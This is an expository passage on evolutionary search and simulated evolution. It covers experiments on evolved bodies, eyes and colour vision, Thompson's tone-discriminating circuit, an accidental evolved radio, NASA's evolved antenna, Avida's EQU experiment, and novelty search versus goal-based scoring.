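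Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022), in *The Introspective Agent*, found a similar dependence in simulated predators. They gave each predator a speed, a range of vision and a capacity for planning, and set the planning capacity by how heavily training weighted later rewards. Predators with high planning capacity caught twice as many prey as those with low capacity when their vision was long-range, 1.48 times as many when it was medium-range, and 0.95 times as many when it was short-range.

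These predators did not evolve, but the result helps predict what would happen if they did. In the breeder's equation, the selection gradient on planning would be close to zero in a short-sighted population and become positive as vision improved. The same task can therefore favour different abilities at different stages of a search.

### Bodies that learn new tasks

Combining an evolutionary loop with a learning loop predates the eye study. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021), from a group at Stanford, used this method to study how terrain affects the evolution of bodies. Auerbach and Bongard had earlier measured the complexity of bodies evolved in different environments, while the Stanford group measured how well such bodies could learn new tasks.

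Their bodies have a spherical head and up to ten limbs. A run starts with 576 random bodies and trains a new neural network to control each one for 5 million steps. The program then repeatedly picks four bodies at random, makes a mutated copy of the best, trains the copy from scratch, and removes the oldest body from the population. A run covers about 4,000 bodies and ten generations on average.

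The researchers ran the search three times in each of three environments. The first was flat ground, and the second was a course of hills, steps and rubble that changed in every trial. In the third, the body had to push a box to a target across similar obstacles. On flat ground, many bodies moved by falling forward and catching themselves with a single limb attached to the head. On the obstacle course, bodies tended to have a symmetrical pair of limbs on the head, which made them steadier. The box-pushers evolved arms that reached forward like pincers.

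Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight new tasks, such as running back and forth, climbing a slope and moving a ball. The box-pushing bodies did better than the flat-ground bodies on seven tasks. The bodies from the obstacle course without a box did better than the flat-ground bodies on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, and about equally well on the two that involved moving objects. When the researchers cut training to a fifth of its length, both groups' advantage over the flat-ground bodies grew on all tasks. Bodies from harder environments therefore learned faster and reached higher scores. However, terrain alone can't be credited for the box-pushing bodies' results, because they also evolved under a different goal.

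Learning also became faster as bodies evolved in all three environments. The average training time needed to reach a fixed level of fitness halved within ten generations, although the program scored bodies only on their performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured bodies that wasted less energy and stayed upright without active control. Such bodies are easier to control, so they learn faster and finish with higher scores. Selecting for final performance would therefore also have increased learning speed. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation within each generation, where the more energy-efficient bodies learned faster and scored higher.

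A control experiment in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* gives partial support from a different system, in which robots inherit a controller and then improve it by learning. The gain from learning grew over the generations, but more slowly when the researchers gave each offspring a random body. Evolved bodies therefore contributed to the increase, and the inherited controllers probably did too, since the gain also grew with random bodies. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much a body helps learning. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) proposes estimating it from learning curves, with a separate estimate of the highest performance the body could reach.

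### Terrain is only part of the task

Evolving bodies on flat ground can also produce ones that adapt well to new tasks. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) describes LOKI, a search that uses the same kinds of body as Gupta and colleagues but only flat ground. LOKI divides the possible bodies into 40 groups of similar designs, and bodies compete only within their own group. All the bodies in a group share a controller, so testing each one takes less computation, and a search can examine about 3 million bodies instead of 4,000.

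After training on new tasks, the resulting bodies earned an average reward of 1,908 on bumpy ground, compared with 981 for bodies from Gupta and colleagues' method. For pushing a box up a slope, the averages were 3,148 and 1,519. LOKI also replaces mutation with random sampling from each group, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local competition. It still shows that a search on flat ground can produce versatile bodies if other parts of the method change.

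In *RoboMorph* (2024), a language model, rather than random mutation, proposes the robot designs, and the search still found a different best body for each of four terrains. The best body for ridged ground, for example, was a four-legged robot with long limbs and knees that swing upward. However, the language model may already associate such legs with rough ground, so selection may have contributed less to this match between body and terrain than it would under random mutation.

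Even the rule for ending a trial can affect which bodies evolve. Gupta and colleagues stopped a trial when a robot's head fell below half its starting height. They report that without this rule, almost all the robots immediately fell over and moved like snakes. Selection for forward movement on flat ground also led to snake-like bodies in *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024), as it had in Miras and colleagues' experiments.

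In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) measured the effect of this rule on 100 bodies evolved by Gupta and colleagues' method. They trained new controllers for all the bodies to walk on flat ground, changing only how far a robot could fall before the program restarted it. The table compares the standard rule, which restarts a robot when its torso drops below 20 per cent of its starting height, with training in which falls never caused a restart. The reward per step is close to forward speed in metres per second.

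| Where the bodies evolved | Reward with standard restarts | Reward without restarts | Average share of reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 2.43 | 1.45 | 55% |
| Obstacle course | 2.30 | 2.00 | 84% |
| Obstacle course with a box | 2.65 | 2.09 | 72% |

The flat-ground bodies were slightly better at walking on flat ground than those from the obstacle course without a box when training used standard restarts, but clearly worse when it used none, possibly because bodies selected for speed on predictable ground had rarely needed to recover from awkward positions. The result supports the view that terrain has a lasting effect on what a body can do, but it also means that any ranking of bodies depends on how their controllers learned. When the researchers compared training without restarts to a stricter rule that restarted robots at 50 per cent of their starting height, the two rankings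 of the 100 bodies had a correlation of only 0.21. The correlation would have been about 0.89 if only the random seeds had differed.

### Colour vision as a second test

Simulated colour vision also tests whether a task can reproduce known biology. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024) models opsins, the light-sensitive proteins in the eye, each of which responds most strongly at a particular wavelength. The model must label every part of an image, and its accuracy is the average overlap between the labelled regions and the true ones. The program adjusts the opsins' peak wavelengths by gradient training instead of selection. *Paleoinspired Vision* justifies this by citing a mathematical result that evolving a neural network through very small mutations is equivalent to gradient training with random noise.

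They simulated three changes known from vertebrate history:

- **Early mammals** lost two of their ancestors' four types of colour opsin, probably while they were active at night. In simulated dim light, the peaks of the two remaining opsins moved from 620 and 375 nanometres to 548 and 433, within the ranges of living placental mammals. Accuracy was 30.5 per cent with two opsins and 26.3 per cent with four.
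- **Primates** later gained a third type through the duplication of a gene. Two copies of an opsin that started at 560 nanometres separated to 547 and 582, close to the values of 540 and 580 that the researchers use for human-like vision.
- **Squirrelfish** that live deeper have opsins tuned to bluer light. The simulated peak fell from 496 nanometres at the surface to 481 at a depth of 70 metres, and the measured values for nine species range from 481 to 502.

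The primate experiment also showed that different tasks can produce similar abilities. When the researchers replaced labelling with detecting apples or counting them, the two copies still separated to about 545 and 581 nanometres. All three tasks require the system to distinguish apples from leaves, which may be why they favour nearly the same colour vision.

The match with animals depends on the model's constraints as well as the task. The researchers gave each opsin a bell-shaped response, started its peak at a biologically plausible wavelength, and allowed the peak to move by at most half a nanometre per round of training. When they allowed responses of any shape, accuracy in the early-mammal experiment was almost as high, at 29.0 per cent, but the peaks settled at 487 and 495 nanometres, unlike those of real mammals. In the primate experiment, accuracy was slightly higher without the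 constraints, at 49.4 per cent compared with 48.0 per cent.

The images are another weakness. The mammal and fish simulations used pictures of building façades with some vegetation and soil, which the researchers altered to imitate dim light or deep water. For the apples, they estimated the full colour spectrum from ordinary photographs and warn that errors in these estimates could create false patterns. The length of training may also matter, because in a related deep-sea simulation the peak was still falling by more than 4 nanometres every 50 rounds when training ended. The order of the squirrelfish results by depth is therefore stronger evidence than the close match at 70 metres.

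The researchers conclude that such agreement can support the claim that a pressure is enough to move a trait in a known direction. They do not take it as proof that the pressure was necessary in history or the only cause, or that accuracy on the task is equivalent to reproductive success. They are most confident about the squirrelfish, where measurements of specimens, reconstructed ancestry and molecular evidence agree, and less confident that eating fruit was the main reason primates evolved three-colour vision. They also simulated deep-sea fish with several versions of the opsin used in dim light. Five initially identical opsins spread over 4 nanometres when the scene contained glowing organisms, compared with 0.3 nanometres when it did not. The separation is larger in real fish, which the researchers take as a sign that other factors were involved.

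## Why do some evolved solutions look nothing like human or animal ones?

The simulated eyes and colour receptors resembled those of animals partly because the researchers supplied light sensors, optical material and limits taken from biology. Searches with fewer such limits have produced circuits and antennas unlike anything an engineer would normally design. In three well-documented cases, much of the strangeness can be traced to particular features of the search.

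### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each cell of the chip computes a simple logical function. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which a genotype of 1,800 bits described completely.

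An engineer would normally time the incoming signal with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible with 100 such cells.

The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. Apart from small calibration factors, the score was:

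score = | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

The calibration factors gave a score of zero to circuits that copied the input to the output. Without these factors, the search got stuck on such circuits. Earlier experiments, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed. Thompson concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements.

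The best of the 50 random circuits in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with irregular waveforms in between. After about 4,100 generations, it switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The experiment took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without harming performance. That left 32 working cells, linked by many feedback loops. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but holding it constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

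The circuit worked across the temperature range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

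Lehman and colleagues later wrote that the circuit exploited manufacturing peculiarities of its particular chip. Thompson suspected this too, but his paper reports no test on a second chip. It proposes scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that work on all of them.

### A search for an oscillator that produced a radio

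Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steadily repeating signal, with a frequency of 25 kilohertz. Oscillators usually get their timing from capacitors. Layzell supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a score of this form:

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

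Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the output stays exactly at the target frequency. Only a was scored below 60 hertz, so that the 50-hertz hum of the mains supply could not count as oscillation.

Layzell included the separate reward for strength because randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate. In preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve. The new formula gave the search a starting point but also rewarded circuits that amplified noise.

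Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond test to pass for oscillation. Metal tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. They fed into an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit sensitive to very faint signals. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

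The radio's score depended on those computers, so it would presumably have dropped in a room without them. The real oscillators were fragile too. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was attached, because it gave the current a path to ground.

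Bird and Layzell argue that the radio had acquired a new sense, and that a simulation could not have produced it because a programmer has to specify in advance which signals exist and how each one affects each component. They say a new sensor can evolve only if the device is in the physical world and its parts have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. The only earlier example they know of is a device that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew between electrodes in a dish of iron solution. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day the threads grew into an "ear" that distinguished a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. According to *Metasensor* (2024), sensor evolution in robotics still often means choosing sensors from a library that the designer provides.

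### An antenna for a small satellite

Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for the three satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched in 2006 and were each about half a metre across. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide, and reflect little of the signal back into the transmitter. At angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

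The genotype was a short program of drawing commands, such as "extend the wire by this length" or "rotate by this angle". It drew one arm, and the system added three copies to make a four-armed antenna. The search minimised the product of three penalties:

F = reflection × error in signal strength × number of weak directions

While the best antenna was undergoing flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a signal within 40 degrees of its axis, at least about a third as strong as the ideal antenna's. Four-armed symmetry cancels the signal along the axis, so further selection on the shape of the arms could not have solved the problem. The researchers switched to a single unbranched arm. Because the satellites would spin, they also replaced the count of weak directions with a penalty for uneven signal strength around the antenna. Within a month they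 had a new antenna, an irregularly bent wire, which passed its tests.

A contractor had designed a conventional antenna of four coiled wires for the same mission. On a model of the satellite, a pair of conventional antennas reached 38 per cent efficiency, one of each reached 80 per cent, and a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent. The evolved antenna also sent a strong signal over a wider range of angles and did not need the extra circuit that the coiled wires required. But *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the two designs as comparable in performance, so the efficiency figures do not establish that the evolved one was better overall. Three copies of the evolved antenna flew successfully from March to June 2006.

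The antenna therefore worked well outside the simulator, in the conditions that its score represented. The first design no longer met the requirements after they changed, and people had to judge why it had failed in order to adapt the search.

### Four sources of strangeness

A criterion that differs from the pressures on human ancestors can produce strange results. The radio is the clearest of the three cases, since its score rewarded a strong signal from any source. Lehman and colleagues describe another example, in which researchers searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the evolved robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The criterion explains less about the satellite antenna, because the contractor produced a conventional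 design for the same mission.

Evolved solutions can also look strange because the body or physical medium is unfamiliar. Thompson's circuit and Layzell's oscillators depended on electrical properties of their components that have no close equivalent in an animal's body, and they behaved differently when the components or the temperature changed. Simulated bodies can have the same effect. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose main motor had been disabled by a fault. The evolved controller turned the arm slowly at the elbow and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot towards the target.

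Evolved systems also don't have to be understood or repaired. Engineers divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and then ignore the details inside each one. Otherwise, as Thompson points out, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Thompson scored circuits only on their output, so selection could favour interactions that an engineer would have suppressed. Layzell's oscillators remain hard to explain, and a simulation that included the stray electrical effects he expected did not oscillate. But this only explains why evolved systems differ from engineered ones, not why they differ from animals, which did not evolve to be easy to understand either.

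The last source of difference is the lack of inherited designs. Animals evolve by modifying what their ancestors had. Bird and Layzell, for example, trace part of the mammalian middle ear back to a bone that supported the jaw in fish, and before that the gills. Engineers usually start from designs that already work. The antenna search started from a 4-millimetre wire and a set of drawing commands. This search is the best evidence for this source because the evolved antenna and the contractor's were subject to the same physics and served the same mission. Even so, the researchers drew on experience when they chose a simple wire antenna, and they later excluded branches because branching wires were hard to build precisely.

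Evolved solutions can also keep leftovers from earlier in the search. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer with a tiny, apparently useless fin on its back. The fin was a large block early in the creature's evolution. Mutation in that system could shrink body parts but never remove them, so the block shrank to the minimum size and moved to where it did the least harm.

### When evolved systems resemble living ones

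Many evolved systems resemble living things. Lehman and colleagues devote a category of their collection to results that converge on biology. In one example, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes. Two of the cube materials contracted in opposition to each other, and two others were passive, one soft and one stiff. Some robots evolved separate regions of the two contracting materials and crawled like inchworms. Others evolved long, thin legs supported by the stiff material and galloped like horses.

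The resemblance has a mechanical explanation. For a body to bend back and forth, one side has to shorten while the other lengthens, and then they have to switch, as the biceps and triceps do in a human arm. A long, thin leg buckles under the body's weight unless something stiff carries the load. The researchers supplied materials similar to muscle and bone, so selection explains only how the robots used them.

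The other example involves Drake's rule, according to which the size of a microbe's genome is inversely proportional to its mutation rate. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built a simulation called Aevol to study gene order, and it reproduced this rule although nobody had designed it to. The rule even held for stretches of the genome without genes, which no existing model had predicted.

Here the shared constraint is copying with errors. As a simplified illustration, suppose each position in a genome has a probability u of starting a damaging error. A genome with L positions is then copied without damage with probability:

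(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

If u, the chance of damage at each position, is one in 1,000, a genome of 1,000 positions escapes damage about 37 per cent of the time. If u doubles, the genome has to shrink to 500 positions to do as well. Stretches without genes add to the risk, because an error that deletes or duplicates a long section can start in one and destroy a gene beside it. Lehman and colleagues attribute the limit on genome size to selection for robustness against such errors. The argument applies whether the genome consists of DNA or computer memory.

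Convergence is therefore most likely when a constraint rules out nearly all the alternatives. Any walking body has to support its weight, and any lineage has to copy its genome well enough to persist, but a circuit can separate two tones in many different ways. The collection is not good evidence of how common convergence is, because its organisers chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions.

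### Mental skills without a human profile

The same reasoning applies to mental skills. Human ancestors had to find food, deal with allies and rivals, and raise children who took many years to mature. People recognise faces without effort but need years of schooling to do long division. A system that evolves under a different criterion need not find the same things easy. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, thought it unlikely that an AI system would match humans evenly across all skills, unless perhaps it closely copied a human brain.

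It is risky to infer one of an evolved system's abilities from another. A person who can tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one can usually also tell 1 kilohertz from 1.5. Thompson's circuit can do only the first, because its output stays at 0 volts for every frequency below about 1.6 kilohertz. In terms of the breeder's equation, the correlations among human abilities reflect human genes and upbringing, and another population may have quite different ones. A search that starts from a model trained on human writing is a partial exception, since its candidates inherit some of the human correlations.

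Similar demands can still produce similar skills. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and tool use, as did crows, whose lineage split from the human one about 300 million years ago. One captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. However, different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, and further evolution may not be able to build the crow's mechanism up to human-level reasoning. Chess programs, for example, beat human players with methods that don't transfer easily to other tasks.

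### What human evolution shows about evolving intelligence by computer

Several writers have argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom examine a version of this argument that concerns evolutionary search directly. It has three premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing it is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
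3. Computers will before long be able to carry out as much selection as nature did.

Their main objection is to the second premise. Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation makes this observation, however unlikely its own origin was, so the observation alone is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

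How far other evidence can still support the premise depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. One principle, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers like oneself exist. It makes the one-in-10^1000 scenario negligible almost regardless of the biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this objectionable. A rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, treats oneself as a random draw from all observers of some kind, and under it only facts that human existence does not guarantee can support the premise.

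Humans could have evolved without octopuses or crows, so the existence of these animals is evidence that getting from the first nervous systems to complex learning was not extraordinarily hard. It doesn't show how hard it was to evolve nervous systems in the first place, which happened only once, or to get from crow-like abilities to human ones.

Timing provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. If the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and humans appeared after 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets on which intelligence appears at least this early is:

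(4.4 / 5.5)^n = 0.8^n

The probability is 21 per cent for seven steps and about two in ten billion for 100, so a history with hundreds of such steps is very unlikely. A few such steps remain possible, and even one could be almost arbitrarily improbable.

The third premise concerns computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons exist in the world's animals at any one time, about a tenth of them in insects. They estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution with that many neurons in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, though the figures they list for computation per neuron imply a lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at 10^16 operations per second, and a century of growth at the rate they cite would multiply that speed by about 10^15.

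A designer could evolve intelligence with much less computation than natural selection would require, because natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and larger brains needed more energy and took longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. They also think the most efficient environment for evolving intelligence would probably be quite unlike that of human ancestors, with tests of abstract reasoning instead of fast reactions or sharp vision. Each such shortcut reduces the computation the search needs, but also makes human evolution a weaker guide to which abilities the search will produce.

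## Why can rewarding only the final goal fail to produce it?

Selection can favour an ability only once some candidate has it. Until then, a search that rewards only that ability gives every candidate zero reward and is no better than random trial and error.

Suppose an ability needs five parts, and a random change produces any given part in one offspring in 1,000. If the parts are useless on their own and quickly disappear, all five have to arise in the same offspring, which happens about once in 10^15 offspring. If each part earns a small reward, selection keeps it once it appears, so the search needs about 1,000 offspring per part, or 5,000 in all. Real searches fall between these extremes, because a useless part can survive for a while by luck.

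### A logic function that needed simpler ones

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested this idea with Avida, a computer world in which programs copy themselves and compete for space. Each population started with 3,600 copies of one 50-instruction program. The program needed 15 of its instructions to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors occasionally changed, added or deleted an instruction.

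An organism could speed up its reproduction by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. Harder functions earned larger rewards. The two easiest doubled the speed at which an organism ran its code, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match and a 0 wherever they differ. An output with even one wrong digit earned no reward. The only logical operation among the 26 available instructions was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to move the strings to the right places.

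The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last could not. The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more genotypes, about 21 million on average, compared with 12 million where all nine functions earned rewards. They produced more because their genomes tended to be smaller and copied faster.

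The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, each leaving out one or two of the simpler functions. At least one population evolved EQU under every set, so no single function or pair was indispensable. Having several simpler functions to build on mattered more. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU with all nine rewards, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform between four and eight of the other functions.

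In one population studied in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of these instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of those 35 also contributed to simpler functions. The last mutation changed only one instruction, but it completed a mechanism that had mostly evolved through selection for other functions.

The path to EQU in this population had 111 steps, of which 45 increased fitness (here, the rate of reproduction), 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The step just before EQU broke the organism's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended in this way on a mutation that was harmful when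 it arose. A search that bred only from its best candidates would probably have discarded those ancestors.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from other useful functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve by small steps, but it is less useful to a designer. The researchers knew in advance how many NAND operations each function needed and set the rewards accordingly, whereas nobody has comparable information for most abilities that people would like to evolve.

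### When a higher score leads the wrong way

In the EQU-only world, the reward gave no information until the function appeared. A score can also give the wrong information. Suppose a genotype consists of four switches, and the score depends on how many are on:

| Switches on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The best genotype has all four switches on, but turning on a switch lowers the score unless the other three are already on. A search that changes one switch at a time and keeps the improvements will usually turn all the switches off and stop there. Researchers call a problem "deceptive" when following higher scores leads away from the best solution.

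Adding rewards for partial success can separate candidates that would otherwise score the same, but still mislead the search. For example, Layzell's reward for a strong output favoured circuits that picked up radio signals.

### Starting with an easier goal

One remedy, incremental evolution, starts the search with an easier fitness function and later switches to the real one. Fukunaga's *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* tested it on a small probe that NASA planned to drop on Mars, where it would bury itself in the ground. The search chose the length and diameter of the part that penetrates the soil. The score was the depth this part reached divided by its length, and a design that would bounce off the surface scored zero.

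The target was moderately hard soil. In each run, a population of 50 designs evolved for 30 generations on soil of a different hardness, then for 70 generations on the target soil. On average over 30 runs, starting with the softest soil gave better results than using the target soil throughout, and starting with very hard soil gave worse results.

Fukunaga argues that "easy lessons should come before hard ones" is too vague an explanation to predict when the method will work. Each design had only two numbers to choose, so he could plot the score of every combination. The best designs were in about the same place on the plot for all the soils. On soft soil, every design that could physically be built penetrated the ground, so the scores formed a fairly smooth surface. On hard soil, many designs bounced off, and their scores of zero were scattered among the good scores. He concludes that the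 first goal should have its best solutions near those of the final goal, with a smoother surface leading to them.

To meet the first condition, a designer must already know something about where the solution is, which is what the search is supposed to find out. A designer can make a good guess for a probe with two measurements, but for a long sequence of abilities they would have to know the stepping stones, the intermediate forms that can lead to the final ability. Avida's rewards required less foresight because all nine were available from the start and the organisms could acquire the functions in any order.

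### Trying to breed the same pictures again

The stepping stones may also look nothing like the goal. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) investigated this with six pictures from Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. They used the same software to try to evolve each picture again, this time scoring images automatically by their resemblance to the target.

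The score compared the brightness of each point, and the change in brightness between neighbouring points, with the target's. For a single feature with value c in the candidate and t in the target, the difference was:

d = 1 − e^(−5 × |c − t|)

The fitness of a picture was 1 minus the square of the average difference, so a perfect copy scored 1. A run succeeded if it reached 0.75. The researchers ran the automatic search 20 times for each picture, with populations of 150 instead of the website's 15 and up to 30,000 generations per run.

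| Picture | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections in the new networks | Connections in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

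The software and its way of encoding pictures had already produced all six, so Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the score. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept them because they were appealing in their own right, but a search for a skull would have discarded them. The early ancestors of the eye also looked nothing like an eye.

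The researchers checked whether a poor measure of resemblance could explain the failures. They gave the search the correct network structure for the simplest picture, so that it only had to find the strengths of five connections, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a more accurate measure would produce worse results, because it would more heavily penalise ancestors that look unlike the final picture. This argument applies to any measure of resemblance, but not to every possible score. A score that rewarded symmetry first and resemblance later might have done better, but they did not test one.

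A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the skull as a target only after visitors had produced it without being asked to. They say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and visitors who came to the site wanting a specific picture were often frustrated. The experiment is good evidence that aiming at a distant target can fail, but not that searching without a target will reach one chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a search by the variety of interesting things it discovers. That measure suits an art website better than an engineering project that needs a specific device, such as an antenna.

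Even in the successful runs, the networks for the two simplest pictures had about four times as many connections as the originals. The researchers explain that the score rewards any small change that makes part of the picture look more like the target, so the search keeps adding pieces to fix one part at a time. Such a network may be harder to improve later, like the trained skull network described earlier.

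However, Kumar and colleagues used gradient training to reproduce the skull as a fixed target. The obstacle that Woolley and Stanley found therefore depends on how the search moves as well as on the target.

### Selecting for difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal from the criterion altogether. In their algorithm, novelty search, the designer decides which features of behaviour to record during a test, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. A candidate's score is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours:

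novelty of x = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of x, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. The most novel candidates become parents. Any candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive, so later candidates that repeat its behaviour score low on novelty. The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only to determine when to stop.

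For example, suppose earlier robots in a corridor stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 2.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres is 3 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3. The exit's position does not affect either score.

Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm on simulated robots in two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. In the harder maze, robots had to move well away from the exit before they could reach it. One search scored robots on how close to the exit they finished, another scored them on the novelty of their final position, and a third chose parents at random. All three varied neural networks in the same way, and each was run 40 times per maze.

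| Parents chosen by | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty of final position | 40 | 39 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, scoring robots on closeness to the goal was no more useful than ignoring their performance. In the medium maze, it worked every time but took about 56,000 tests, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. It also produced larger networks, averaging 67 connections compared with 25 for novelty search, which matches the oversized networks in the Picbreeder experiment.

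In the second test, a two-legged robot had to walk in a physics simulation. Its only sensors detected whether each foot was touching the ground. One search scored the distance the robot covered in 15 seconds, while novelty search scored how novel its path was, based on its position recorded once per second. Across 50 runs of each search, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the distance score. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best robot from the distance search. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

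The distance score favours a robot that falls forward as far as possible, and a robot making its first clumsy attempt to step may fall sooner. Novelty search rewards the clumsy attempt because it is different. It also rewards new ways of falling, but the easy ones soon run out, and then a robot can do something new only by staying up for longer. Selecting for novelty can therefore produce competence, as long as incompetent behaviours soon start to repeat.

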